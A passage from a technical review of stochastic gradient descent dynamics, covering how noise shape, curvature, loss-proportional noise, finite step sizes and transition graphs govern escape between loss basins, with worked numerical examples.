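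Zhu and colleagues' proposition generalizes this. Let λ₁ be the largest curvature, u₁ its direction and d the number of parameters. The proposition assumes that the noise along u₁ is at least a · λ₁ · Tr(Σ)/Tr(H) for some a > 0, which means that the sharpest direction gets a reasonable share of the noise. Then Tr(HΣ) is at least a · λ₁² · Tr(Σ)/Tr(H), since the other directions can only add to it. Uniform noise of the same total size gives Tr(Σ) · Tr(H)/d. Dividing one by the other,

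advantage of aligned noise ≥ a · d · (λ₁ / Tr(H))²

The advantage is large when a few directions hold most of the curvature. Specifically, the proposition requires all but a few curvatures to be below λ₁/d^r, where r is more than ½. For r between ½ and 1, the advantage grows with the number of parameters, d, as a · d^(2r−1). The requirement seems realistic, because Zhu and colleagues found that in a network with 11,330 parameters, the 140th-largest curvature was only about 1% of the largest.

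The name "escaping efficiency" is misleading, though, because the calculation includes no saddle or barrier. At long times, the exponential terms in the formula vanish and the expected rise in loss settles at ¼ Tr(Σ), regardless of how the noise aligns with the curvature. In this model, aligned noise only brings the network to that level sooner. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021) say in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* that physicists would more properly call the measure a thermalization rate, the speed at which a system settles into its usual fluctuations.

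Zhu and colleagues connect their measure to escape through Markov's inequality, by which the chance of the loss being at least ΔL above the minimum is at most the expected rise divided by ΔL. This bound is usually very loose. In a one-parameter valley with an expected rise of 0.01 and a barrier of 0.2, the bound is 5%. For Gaussian fluctuations, the actual chance of being that high at any moment is about 8 in a million. Calculating how often the network crosses the barrier requires an argument like Kramers's.

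### Curvature in the exponent

Xie and colleagues supplied one in 2020. They followed Kramers's derivation but gave the noise a different strength at the minimum and at the saddle. With D = ηH/(2B), a local temperature along the escape direction replaces the single temperature T:

T_a = η H_ae / (2B) near the minimum, and T_b = η |H_be| / (2B) near the saddle

where H_ae is the curvature at the minimum in that direction and H_be is the negative curvature at the saddle. They then split the climb at an intermediate point. T_a applies to the first part, a share s of the barrier height, and T_b applies to the rest. The factor exp(ΔL/T) in the escape time becomes exp(sΔL/T_a + (1 − s)ΔL/T_b), and substituting the two temperatures gives their Theorem 3.2:

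τ = (2π / |H_be|) · exp[ (2BΔL/η) · ( s/H_ae + (1 − s)/|H_be| ) ]

The parts of the formula have the following effects:

- 2B/η is the inverse of the noise level that the training settings fix. Doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate doubles the exponent.
- ΔL multiplies the whole exponent, as it does under uniform noise.
- 1/H_ae makes escape from a sharp minimum faster, because the noise there is stronger.
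- 1/|H_be| does the same for a sharply curved pass.
- s lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much each of the two curvatures counts. It depends on the route, and the theory does not predict it.

Under uniform noise, curvature appears only in the factor in front of the exponential, so making a valley five times as sharp in one direction shortens the escape time by a factor of √5, about 2.2. In Xie and colleagues' formula, the same change divides part of the exponent by five, which can change the escape time by orders of magnitude.

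When the noise is exactly proportional to the Hessian, the determinants in the Eyring–Kramers formula disappear. In every direction that descent and noise share, the variance of the runs in the valley is D/H, which equals η/(2B) whatever the curvature. Runs spread no farther along flat directions than along sharp ones, because the noise in flat directions is weaker by the same factor as the curvature. Being slightly flatter in very many directions therefore doesn't help a valley retain runs, and only the curvature along the escape route matters.

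The formula also means that a higher pass can be easier to cross than a lower one. With B = 100, η = 0.1, s = ½ and a saddle curvature of 10, a pass 0.01 high approached along a direction of curvature 0.1 has an exponent of 101. A pass 0.05 high approached along a direction of curvature 10 has an exponent of only 10. Xie and colleagues conclude that escapes happen mainly along the few sharp directions, and that diffusion along the nearly level paths Draxler and colleagues found between trained networks is negligible. So SGD noise will not necessarily carry a network along an almost flat path between two solutions.

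The two-temperature step is the weakest part of the derivation. On a smooth route from a minimum to a pass, the curvature along the route changes from positive to negative, so it is zero at some point where the loss is still rising. If the noise were proportional to the curvature everywhere, it would vanish at that point and the network could not get past. Real minibatch noise need not vanish there, since C ≈ H/B is an approximation for the neighborhood of minima and saddles. But the escape time then depends on the noise strength in the middle of the slope, which the curvatures at the two ends do not determine.

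Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi–potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function*, give a more general treatment that takes in the whole route. They assign each route a cost, which is high where the route climbs against the gradient in directions with little noise. For weak noise, the cheapest way out of the valley determines the exponent of the escape time. With one parameter, its value is

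∫ L′(θ) / D(θ) dθ, taken from the minimum to the pass

For constant D this integral is ΔL/T, as in Kramers's law. Xie and colleagues' exponent is in effect an approximation to the integral that uses only two values of D. It is a reasonable guide to how escape times change with batch size, learning rate and sharpness, and their simulations support those trends. But if only the curvatures at the two ends are known, its value for a particular barrier depends on unmeasured noise.

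### When the worse basin wins

Xie and colleagues' Proposition 1 uses the escape times to say where training ends up. Suppose two valleys share a pass and training has gone on long enough for the traffic in both directions to balance. The share of runs in each valley, multiplied by its escape rate, must then be the same for both, so the share of runs in valley a is

P(a) = τ_a / (τ_a + τ_b)

where τ_b here is the escape time from the other valley. A valley that takes 50 times as long to leave holds 50 times as many runs.

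This can favor a basin with a higher loss. With the same settings as before (B = 100, η = 0.1, s = ½ and a saddle curvature of 10), compare a flat basin with a sharp one whose loss is lower by 0.0005:

| | Flat basin | Sharp basin |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature at the minimum | 2 | 10 |
| Barrier height ΔL | 0.0100 | 0.0105 |
| Exponent | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Escape time in steps | about 2,500 | about 50 |

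The exponent is 20 × (0.25 + 0.05) = 6 for the flat basin and 21 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 2.1 for the sharp one. SGD therefore spends e^3.9, or about 50, times as long in the flat basin, even though its loss is higher. For the two basins to be equally likely, the sharp basin's loss would have to be lower by 0.02, which is 40 times the actual gap and twice the height of the flat basin's barrier.

The theory assumes weak noise. Xie and colleagues suggest that the barrier should be at least six times the local temperature, but here it is only 2.1 times for the sharp basin. Raising the batch size to 300 meets this condition, with exponents of 18 for the flat basin and 6.3 for the sharp one. The preference for the flat basin then grows to about 120,000 to 1. On average, a run that starts in the sharp basin leaves after about 3,400 steps, while one that starts in the flat basin stays for about 400 million.

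At that batch size, a run of a million steps would almost always end in the flat basin, wherever it began. The limit on the odds under uniform noise does not apply here, because a network can leave the noisier basin quickly and then get stuck in the other.

Curvature-dependent noise makes selection by sharpness much stronger but does not strengthen selection by loss. If two basins have the same curvature and the same s, the theorem reduces to Kramers's exponential with a single effective temperature, and the earlier limit on the odds applies again. A solution with slightly lower loss therefore benefits from this noise only if it is also flatter along the escape route.

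Hu and colleagues reach a related conclusion without the two-temperature approximation. They let the learning rate go to zero after an unlimited training time and find that SGD ends at the lowest point of a quasi-potential, a function built from how difficult the routes between minima are for SGD to follow. For uniform noise in a single valley, the quasi-potential is the loss multiplied by a constant. With several valleys and anisotropic noise, its lowest point can lie in a different valley from the lowest point of the loss, so even an infinitely long run need not end in the valley with the lowest loss. The waiting times are again exponentially long.

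### What finite steps add

All of these calculations use continuous time. Liu and colleagues worked directly with the discrete updates. Near a minimum with curvature h, a step multiplies the distance x from the minimum by 1 − ηh and adds noise with variance η²c, where c is the gradient noise variance. Once the spread of runs has settled, its variance v must satisfy

v = (1 − ηh)² v + η²c, so v = ηc / [h(2 − ηh)]

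The continuous model predicts a variance of ηc/(2h), which is the true variance multiplied by 1 − ηh/2. The prediction is about 5% too small at ηh = 0.1. The true variance is twice the predicted one at ηh = 1 and ten times as large at ηh = 1.8. So even when the noise is proportional to the Hessian, the weights vary more in sharp directions than in flat ones.

A larger spread makes escape easier. In Liu and colleagues' version of the escape rate, the exponent is

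(2BΔL/η) · [ s(1 − ηH_ae/2)/H_ae + (1 − s)/|H_be| ]

The exponent changes only by the factor 1 − ηH_ae/2, which acts like a higher temperature at the minimum. In the example with B = 100, this lowers the exponent from 2.1 to 1.6 for the sharp basin and from 6 to 5.5 for the flat one. Escape from both basins is faster, but the difference between their exponents barely changes. The formula also changes the factor in front of the exponential, but this matters less.

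Liu and colleagues tested the correction by multiplying the loss by a constant r, which scales the barrier and the curvatures together. In the continuous theory, the escape rate divided by the curvature at the pass should not depend on r. In their simulations this ratio rose with r, as the discrete formula predicts, although they had to fit an overall constant. They also use the approximation C ≈ H/B, which they call somewhat crude and which made their theory slightly overestimate the spread of the parameters in a linear regression task.

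### Minima too sharp for the learning rate

The discrete formula for the variance goes to infinity as ηh approaches 2. Above that value, each step of plain gradient descent overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the opposite side. Escape then doesn't require a rare sequence of random kicks, and the escape time depends little on the height of the barrier. At a learning rate of 0.1, this happens at any minimum with a curvature above 20. Momentum μ multiplies this limit by at most 1 + μ.

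Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, showed that SGD has a second way of becoming unstable. Even when the average curvature is low enough, the curvature on single examples may vary too much. They consider minima at which the network fits every example exactly, so every single-example gradient is zero and a network placed precisely at the minimum would stay there. With one parameter and a batch size of 1, the average squared distance from the minimum changes at each step by a factor of

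(1 − ηa)² + η²s²

In this formula, a is the average curvature over the examples and s is the standard deviation of that curvature, called non-uniformity. This s is unrelated to the s in the escape formula. If the factor exceeds 1, any small displacement grows exponentially.

Their illustration has two training examples and two equally good minima, at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 0, both examples have curvature 2. At x = 1, one has curvature 0.2 and the other 3.8, so the average is still 2 but s is 1.8. For a learning rate of 0.7, the factor is 0.16 at x = 0 and 1.75 at x = 1. Plain gradient descent is stable at both minima, but SGD started 0.00001 from x = 1 moves away and ends at x = 0.

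For larger networks and batches, Wu and colleagues derive two necessary conditions for stability when B is much smaller than the dataset:

a ≤ 2/η and s ≤ √B/η

Here a is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and s is the corresponding measure of how much the Hessians of single examples vary. The learning rate affects both limits but the batch size affects only one, so this account, unlike the diffusion theories, doesn't reduce them to the ratio η/B.

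Wu and colleagues tested the conditions on small networks trained with squared error. On a dataset of clothing images, plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 ended with an average sharpness of 19.6, just under the limit of 20. They then added randomly labelled images, and gradient descent found a minimum with a non-uniformity of 51.7. When they switched to SGD at the same learning rate, the limit on non-uniformity was 20 for a batch size of 4 and 100 for a batch size of 100. As predicted, SGD left the minimum with the smaller batch size and stayed with the larger one. It left within a few iterations, whereas they note that noise-driven escape is exponentially slow.

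Zhu and colleagues saw similar quick departures and attributed them to noise aligned with the Hessian. The instability account explains the speed better and also predicts when SGD will stay at a minimum. However, a network that moves from a sharp region to a flatter one may not have crossed a ridge, because both regions may lie in the same basin. The experiment therefore shows that SGD can leave a minimum quickly, but not that it can change basins quickly.

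The continuous model can fail to predict this instability. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* identifies a range of settings in which the continuous approximation predicts a finite spread around the minimum, but the variance of discrete SGD grows exponentially. In Wu and colleagues' illustration, at x = 1, a continuous model with the same noise would be stable up to a learning rate of about 1.23, whereas SGD is stable only up to about 0.55.

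Training cannot settle in a basin that is too sharp or too non-uniform, however low its loss. In the example with curvatures of 2 and 10, both basins are below the sharpness limit at a learning rate of 0.1. At 0.25 the limit drops to 8, and training can no longer settle in the sharp basin even though its loss is lower. When both basins are stable, instability does not favor either one, and a network can move between them only if noise drives it over the barrier.

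## Noise that shrinks as the loss falls

In the theories so far, the noise around a minimum depends on the curvature there. With squared error, it also shrinks as the network fits the data better and disappears if the fit is perfect, so one barrier can be much harder to cross than another of the same height.

### Why a better fit means less noise

The squared-error loss on example n is ℓₙ = ½(fₙ − yₙ)², where fₙ is the network's output and yₙ is the target. Its gradient is the error times the gradient of the output, gₙ = (fₙ − yₙ)∇fₙ. If every error halves while the output gradients stay the same, the loss and the variance of the gradient noise both fall to a quarter of their previous values.

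Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, turn this into a formula for the noise covariance. Near a minimum,

C ≈ (1/BN) Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ = (2/BN) Σₙ ℓₙ ∇fₙ∇fₙᵀ

They then make a decoupling assumption, which is that an example's loss is uncorrelated with its matrix ∇fₙ∇fₙᵀ. The average of the products is then the product of the averages. The average of ℓₙ is L, and the average of the matrices is close to the Hessian H at the minimum, which gives

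C(θ) ≈ 2L(θ)H / B

Here L changes as the network moves around the valley, while H stays fixed. Unlike C ≈ H/B, this formula has consistent units.

The last step leaves out the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the network's output. This part contributes little to the largest eigenvalues, but it supplies all the negative curvature at a saddle. Because the model omits it, the noise doesn't vanish partway up the slope, whereas it would if it were proportional to the full Hessian everywhere.

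Mori and colleagues checked the decoupling assumption on a small network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. The exact and decoupled matrices had similar eigenvalues before training and after 50 and 500 passes through the data, except for extremely small eigenvalues. In two larger image classifiers, the noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early on, when the output gradients were also changing.

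The assumption could still fail in other cases. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II*, points out that the same loss can come from very different distributions of error across the examples. A loss of 0.01 could come from an error of 0.14 on every example, or from an error of 1.4 on one example in a hundred and none on the rest. In the second case all the noise comes from a few examples and points along their gradients, so it need not resemble the noise in the first.

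### From the loss to its logarithm

With this covariance, the continuous model of SGD becomes

dθ = −∇L dt + √(2ηLH/B) dW

Kramers's argument needs noise of constant strength, and here the strength depends on L. Mori and colleagues remove the L by changing the clock. They define a new time τ by dτ = L dt, so that τ advances slowly where the loss is low. Per unit of τ, descent moves the parameters by ∇L/L, which is the gradient of log L, and L cancels from the noise:

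dθ = −∇(log L) dτ + √(2ηH/B) dW

The change of time is random because it depends on the losses that each run passes through. In the new time, the network moves on the landscape of log L, and the noise no longer varies with position in the valley, though it is still stronger in sharp directions.

The escape rate now follows from Kramers's law. Let L* be the loss at the minimum and L_s the loss at the saddle. Let h be the curvature at the minimum along the escape route, and h_s the negative curvature at the saddle. The noise temperature along the route is ηh/B and the barrier is log(L_s/L*), so the exponential turns into a power:

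exp(−log(L_s/L*) · B/(ηh)) = (L_s/L*)^(−B/(ηh))

Two smaller corrections come from the factor in front. Along the route, log L has curvature h/L* at the minimum and h_s/L_s at the saddle. Putting these into Kramers's law and converting back to ordinary time multiplies the rate by √(L*/L_s). In each of the other directions with noise, the runs spread √(L_s/L*) times as widely at the saddle as at the minimum, if the curvature is the same at both, and a wider spread lets more of them through. With n noisy directions in total, the result is

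r = √(h|h_s|) / (2π) · (L_s/L*)^(−E), where E = B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2

Suppose that B = 10, η = 0.1, h = 10 and n = 10, so that the exponent E is 10 + 1 − 5 = 6. A barrier of 0.01 then lengthens the escape time, relative to the relaxation time 2π/√(h|h_s|), by the following factors:

| Loss at the minimum | Loss at the saddle | Ratio | Escape slower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
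| 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 64 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 11 | 1.8 million |

(In the first two rows the barrier is too low for the weak-noise theory, so those figures only indicate that the barrier is no real obstacle.)

The power law approximately reduces to the exponential law when the barrier is small compared with the loss. In that case log(L_s/L*) is about ΔL/L*, and the main factor becomes exp(−ΔL/T) with T = ηhL*/B, which is Kramers's law with a temperature proportional to the loss. The two laws differ noticeably only if the loss rises by a large fraction on the way to the saddle, because the noise then grows during the climb.

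The power law in the formula is in the ratio of the losses, although Huang and Deng summarize the result as a power-law dependence on the learning rate. For a given ratio, the escape time still grows exponentially with B/η, so a straight line in a plot of log escape time against B/η doesn't distinguish the two laws. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, found such a line for small linear networks.

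*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) presented an earlier model in which the noise also grew with the loss. In its two-parameter simulations, more runs escaped when the noise grew more strongly with the loss. The model could reproduce how often SGD escaped, but uniform noise could not.

### Effective dimension

Mori and colleagues call n the effective dimension of a minimum. It is the number of Hessian eigenvalues that are clearly larger than the many near zero. Flat directions matter little because noise proportional to H barely moves the network along them.

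It is hard to estimate n precisely. One of their networks had 7,861 parameters and a largest curvature of 95.6. They estimated n at about 10 by eye and 12.7 by a formula, but 9 best matched the times the loss took to reach a chosen threshold. Using 12.7 instead of 9 changes the exponent by almost 2, which changes the escape time by a factor of about 3.6 when the saddle has twice the loss of the minimum.

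A larger n makes escape easier, and the exponent reaches zero at a critical value:

n_c = 2(B/(ηh) + 1)

When all n directions have curvature h, the stationary density of runs is proportional to L^(−φ), with φ = 1 + B/(ηh). Far from the minimum, L grows as the square of the distance, so the density falls as distance^(−2φ). The volume available at that distance grows as distance^(n−1), so once n exceeds 2φ, which equals n_c, most runs are far from the minimum and the valley no longer confines them.

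In the example with B = 10, n_c is 22. Doubling the learning rate lowers it to 12 and cuts the exponent from 6 to 1. The exact threshold is less certain than the trend, because the theorem describes the limit of very weak noise, in which B/(ηh) is much larger than n.

### The ratio of the losses sets the odds

Suppose that basins A and B share a saddle and have the same curvatures and effective dimension. Once crossings in the two directions balance, the odds of being in A rather than B are (L_B/L_A)^E, where L_A and L_B are the losses at the two minima. A loss gap of 0.001 therefore affects the odds much more when the losses are 0.001 and 0.002 than when they are 2.000 and 2.001.

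The earlier limit for a run of finite length carries over with logarithms. If the run lasts K relaxation times, at least one expected crossing from B requires K · (L_s/L_B)^(−E) ≥ 1. Using the largest exponent this allows gives

odds for A ≤ K^( ln(L_B/L_A) / ln(L_s/L_B) )

For a barrier of 0.1 and a million relaxation times, the limit is 1.15 to 1 when the losses are 2.000 and 2.001, the same as under uniform noise. When the losses are 0.0001 and 0.001, it is about 1,000 to 1, compared with 1.13 to 1 under uniform noise. Loss-proportional noise can therefore select strongly for the better solution, but only if that solution removes a large share of the remaining loss.

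### Trapping at zero loss

The odds for A grow without limit as L_A approaches zero. At zero loss, every example's gradient is zero, so SGD stops moving. The escape formula then gives a rate of zero, whereas the exponential formulas with a fixed temperature give a positive rate. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* makes the related point that exit times in general are infinite without noise, and that guaranteeing finite ones requires noise that stays nonzero in some directions.

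A network close to zero loss still feels some noise. In the companion paper, *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I* (2021), Wojtowytsch works out when that noise is too weak to carry it away. Suppose that near the zero-loss solutions the noise variance is at most σL and the squared gradient is at least ΛL, and let c be the largest curvature. The expected loss after one step is then at most

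[1 − Λη + ½c(Λ + σ)η²] · L

Both descent and noise change the loss by an amount proportional to the loss L. If η is below 2Λ/(c(Λ + σ)), descent outweighs noise however small the loss becomes, and the loss falls exponentially even at a constant learning rate. If the noise were uniform, its effect would not shrink with the loss, which would level off above zero. Wojtowytsch proves that a run starting at a low enough loss stays near zero loss forever with a probability as close to 1 as desired. This guarantee does not cover η above the limit, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that SGD can leave a minimum where the model fits every example.

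Wojtowytsch also constructs a valley with positive loss that SGD never leaves. On part of the slope, even the largest possible noise is too small to overcome the gradient, so SGD cannot climb past it. Real minibatch noise is also bounded, because a dataset has finitely many minibatches. Gaussian models always give a nonzero probability of crossing a finite barrier from such a valley, so they can predict a slow escape where escape is impossible.

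If the noise is unbounded and points in all directions, and every low-loss point lies within some fixed distance of a zero-loss solution, SGD is certain to reach zero loss eventually. Wojtowytsch warns that this may take far too long to matter and that the noise in large networks covers only a few directions. A two-parameter simulation started 1,000 runs on the side of the worse valley and compared loss-proportional noise with uniform noise of equal strength at the ridge. After 1,000 steps, nearly all runs with loss-proportional noise were in the zero-loss valley, while those with uniform noise were still moving back and forth. However, the worse valley was easy to leave, because its lowest loss was about 0.71 and the ridge was only 0.67 above it.

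If two separate sets of solutions both reach zero loss and the noise is weak, Wojtowytsch expects that a run will probably settle in the set it starts near. In the continuous model, noise is weak in this sense when the number of directions in which the loss rises from the set is below a threshold equal to Mori and colleagues' n_c. Later, *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent with applications to deep neural networks* (2024) showed that a run starting close enough to a zero-loss solution has a positive probability of converging to one if the noise is small, and applied this result to linear networks with more parameters than the data require.

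Trapping also depends on the labels staying fixed. Huang and Deng note that if training adds new noise to the labels at each step, the gradients remain noisy even where the loss on the original labels is zero, and the network can keep drifting among the solutions.

### Cross-entropy and unpredictable text

When the probability p of the correct label is close to 1, the cross-entropy loss −ln p is about 1 − p. The gradient with respect to the network's outputs is also about that size, so its square is roughly the square of the loss. Once the network fits every example well, the noise should therefore fall as L². Earlier in training, a minority of badly fitted examples accounts for most of the loss and most of the noise, and both are roughly proportional to the number of such examples.

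Mori and colleagues found both patterns in image classifiers trained with cross-entropy, although the proportional stage was less clear than for squared error. If the noise followed L² all the way to the saddle, the exponent of the escape time would be proportional to 1/L* − 1/L_s, and escape from very low losses would be even slower than under the power law. But cross-entropy never reaches zero, so Wojtowytsch's trapping theorems don't apply to it.

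Even a perfect language model has a positive loss, because the same text can continue in many ways. In general, the noise at a solution is zero only if every sampled loss has zero gradient there, and otherwise a noise floor remains (*Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, 2026).

The biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time has such a floor, at a loss of 0.325. The gradient is p − 1 on heads and p on tails, so its variance is 0.09 at every value of p, whatever the loss. The formula 2LH/B would be wrong even at the minimum, where it gives 0.059/B instead of 0.09/B.

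*When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026), a study of the optimizer Muon, derives the covariance for a model that learns several prediction tasks, each with several possible outcomes. If task j makes up a share pⱼ of the data, the noise in its part of the gradient has covariance

(1/B) · [ pⱼΓⱼ + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) δⱼδⱼᵀ ]

where δⱼ is the difference between the predicted and true probabilities, and Γⱼ is the covariance of the outcomes themselves. The second term fades as the predictions improve. The first stays, and at the optimum pⱼΓⱼ is exactly the Hessian for that task, so the relation C = H/B holds there.

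Even if a language model's noise were proportional to its total loss, the effect on escape would be small. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) reports typical losses of 1.5 to 2 in language-model training. With a minimum at a loss of 2 and a barrier of 0.01, the noise variance would be only 0.5% higher at the saddle than at the minimum. Wojtowytsch finds that when the lowest loss is above zero, the long-run behavior under loss-proportional noise resembles that under uniform noise. So when two language models differ slightly in loss, the uniform-noise limit on the odds is a better guide than the strong selection possible near zero loss.

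Some text has only one correct continuation, such as the answer to a sum. For a task like this, Γⱼ is zero and the gradient noise fades as the model learns the task. Parameters that affect only such text could become trapped, as they would at zero loss, but parameters that also affect less predictable text would still receive noise from that text.

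## Movement among many basins, with and without rare large jumps

The theories so far cover two basins joined by one pass. A real loss landscape may have many of both, and a network that leaves one basin can fall into another that is even harder to leave. The standard mathematical treatment is Freidlin and Wentzell's large deviation theory for weak noise. It measures how unlikely each route between basins is, and it assumes that very large jumps are extremely rare. If they are only moderately rare, a single jump can carry the network over a ridge, and escape times follow different rules.

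### The cost of a route

Suppose that the noise is uniform, with variance σ² per example in each direction. If the network is to follow a route θ(t) with velocity θ̇, descent contributes −∇L and noise has to supply the rest, θ̇ + ∇L. The cost of the route, or its action, adds up the square of this contribution:

S = (B / 2σ²) ∫ |θ̇ + ∇L|² dt

The probability that SGD stays close to the route is roughly exp(−S/η). Following the gradient downhill costs nothing. The cheapest way up comes from rewriting the square:

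|θ̇ + ∇L|² = |θ̇ − ∇L|² + 4 θ̇·∇L

The product θ̇·∇L is the rate at which the loss changes along the route, so the last term integrates to four times the climb ΔL, whatever the route. The other term is never negative, and it is zero when θ̇ = ∇L, which is gradient descent in reverse. The smallest action for the climb is therefore 2BΔL/σ², and the corresponding probability is exp(−2BΔL/(ησ²)) = exp(−ΔL/T). This is the same exponential as in Kramers's formula, derived without any assumption about the shape of the valley.

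The quasi-potential between two points is the least action of any path from one to the other. If the noise is uneven, the path with the least action can again go over a higher pass, as in Xie and colleagues' formula.

*What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory from continuous time to SGD's discrete steps and to noise that need not be Gaussian. How hard it is for noise to produce a given push then depends on how unlikely it is that many minibatch gradients average out to that push. The analysis requires noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, which holds whenever the gradients of single examples are bounded. It also requires some noise in every direction at every point. This second condition fails at zero-loss solutions and is doubtful in large networks, whose noise covers only a few directions.

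### Where SGD spends its time in the long run

To handle many basins, Azizian and colleagues use a transition graph. Each node is a connected set of points with zero gradient (a minimum, a saddle or a maximum). The weight of the edge from node i to node j is the smallest action of any path from i to j, where a path's action measures how improbable it is. The energy Eᵢ of node i is the smallest total weight of any set of edges that has one outgoing edge from every other node and leads from each of them to i. In the long run, SGD with step size η spends a share of its time near node i that is roughly proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/η).

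In the earlier two-valley example, the edge from B to A requires a climb of 0.18, and the edge from A to B requires a climb of 0.20. The difference is the loss gap δ, so the odds of being in A are exp(δ/T). With uniform noise, the same holds for any number of basins. Each basin's energy is its loss times 2B/σ², plus a constant, and the layout of the passes does not affect the long-run odds.

The theorem applies in the limit of a very small learning rate, where the exponential term outweighs every factor in front of it. At realistic noise levels, the widths of the basins still matter.

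If the noise differs between basins, the basin with the lowest energy may not have the lowest loss, as Hu and colleagues also found. A small difference in noise is enough. In the two-valley example, 11% stronger noise in A cancels its advantage by making the exponents for leaving A and B equal. In general, a relative difference in noise of δ/ΔL cancels a loss gap of δ, where ΔL is the barrier height. With a barrier of 0.1 and a gap of 0.001, a 1% difference is enough. Two different solutions seem unlikely to have gradient noise matched to within 1%, so even an unlimited run at a constant learning rate would not reliably favor the one with lower loss.

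Azizian and colleagues also analyze a case where the noise grows with both the loss and the curvature, as in Mori and colleagues' model. They derive a lower bound on the energy of all the other basins relative to a given one. The bound is inversely proportional to the given basin's curvature but depends only logarithmically on its loss. Flatness therefore matters more than depth, and SGD can favor a flatter basin over the deepest one.

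These results assume a constant learning rate. If the learning rate falls to zero, the basin where SGD ends up depends on where it started. As of 2024, the same researchers knew of no result that gave the probability of ending in each basin in that case.

### The time to reach the best basin

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* that SGD takes roughly exp(E/η) steps on average to reach the global minimum, where E depends on the worst trap the run may encounter on the way. They proved upper and lower bounds with the same exponent.

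Their example is a two-parameter function with three minima and two saddles, which form a chain from p₁ to p₅. The losses below are illustrative, but they follow the same pattern:

| Point | Role | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | global minimum | 0.00 |
| p₂ | saddle between p₁ and p₃ | 0.30 |
| p₃ | minimum where the run starts | 0.20 |
| p₄ | saddle between p₃ and p₅ | 0.25 |
| p₅ | minimum on the far side of p₃ | 0.10 |

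A run starting in p₃ usually falls into p₅ before it reaches p₁, because the pass to p₅ is lower. At a temperature of 0.02, climbing back to p₃ takes about e^7.5, or 1,800, relaxation times. From there the run has only about a one in twelve chance of reaching p₁ before it falls into p₅ again. The average wait to reach p₁ is therefore about e¹⁰, or 22,000, relaxation times, which corresponds to the climb of 0.20 from the bottom of p₅ to the top of p₂. The direct climb of 0.10 from p₃ to p₁ would suggest a wait of only e⁵, or about 150, relaxation times.

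The transition graph gives the same answer. Write cᵢⱼ for the climb from pᵢ to pⱼ, with descents free. The average waiting time is a ratio of two sums over graphs, so its exponent is a difference between two costs:

- The cheapest set of edges that leads every point to p₁ costs c₃₂ + c₅₄ = 0.10 + 0.15.
- The cheapest set with one edge fewer that keeps p₃ from reaching p₁ costs the smaller of c₃₄ = 0.05 and c₅₄ = 0.15. Either p₃ drains into p₅ or p₅ drains into p₃.

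The difference is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. Multiplying by 2B/σ² turns it into E. In symbols,

E = (2B/σ²) · [L(p₂) − min(L(p₃), L(p₅))]

so the deeper of the two valleys on the near side of p₂ sets the average time. Azizian and colleagues' simulations of the function support the exponential growth with 1/η.

As in Berglund's three-valley example, a few trapped runs can dominate this average. If p₄ is at 0.36 instead of 0.25, E and the average stay the same, but about 95% of runs reach p₁ after about 150 relaxation times. When training length is limited, the share of runs that have arrived by the end is more informative than the average time.

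For general landscapes, the 2025 paper shows that E is zero from every starting point exactly when every local minimum is also global. The time then grows more slowly than exponentially. The paper also notes that some networks meet this condition, and that in others, bounds on the depth of bad minima give bounds on the time. However, a minimum is bad under the theorem even if its loss is only 0.001 above the best, so a tiny improvement can take exponentially long. The theorem also gives E only to within ±ε, so it cannot predict the number of steps at a realistic learning rate.

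### Fast settling inside a basin

SGD moves much faster within a basin than between basins. Li, Wang and Wang (2024) proved this in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations* for the continuous-time model of networks with normalization layers. These layers rescale the signals inside a network, so multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. The result also assumes weight decay of strength λ, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

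In such a network, the gradient gets larger as the weights get smaller. Weight decay shrinks the weights until the gradient steps are large enough to balance it, and the effective learning rate settles at around √(ηλ). Two very different timescales follow:

- Within a basin, the distribution of networks settles after about 1/(ηλ) steps, apart from a logarithmic factor.
- Escape from the basin takes a time that grows exponentially with 1/√(ηλ).

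If ηλ is 0.0001, settling takes on the order of 10,000 steps, while the escape time is exp(100C) for some constant C. The theorem shows that a run can look as if it has reached equilibrium when it has explored only the basin it started in. It does not rule out escape in practice, because C depends on the landscape and could be small if the barrier is low.

The researchers also trained a small image classifier with 1,786 parameters on 1,280 handwritten digits. They ran SGD 15 times from each of two random starting points, for 800,000 steps, which is about 800 times 1/(ηλ). The distances between runs from the same starting point levelled off, and runs from different starting points stayed much farther apart. A similar test on small photographs gave the same pattern. This fits the theory, but distance alone doesn't prove that a barrier lies between the groups. Two networks can be far apart because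 they have the same neurons in a different order, or because they lie at opposite ends of one long valley.

Another measurement by Li and colleagues supports the earlier warning that two solutions with a high linear barrier between them may still lie in the same basin. Averaging the weights of the 15 runs from one starting point lowered the loss early in training but stopped helping after a few thousand steps. They conclude that the set of solutions within the basin is curved.

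### Escape by one large jump

All these waiting times are long because the network has to climb out of a basin through many small kicks that happen to point the same way. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) proposed in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, which would allow the network to leave it in one step.

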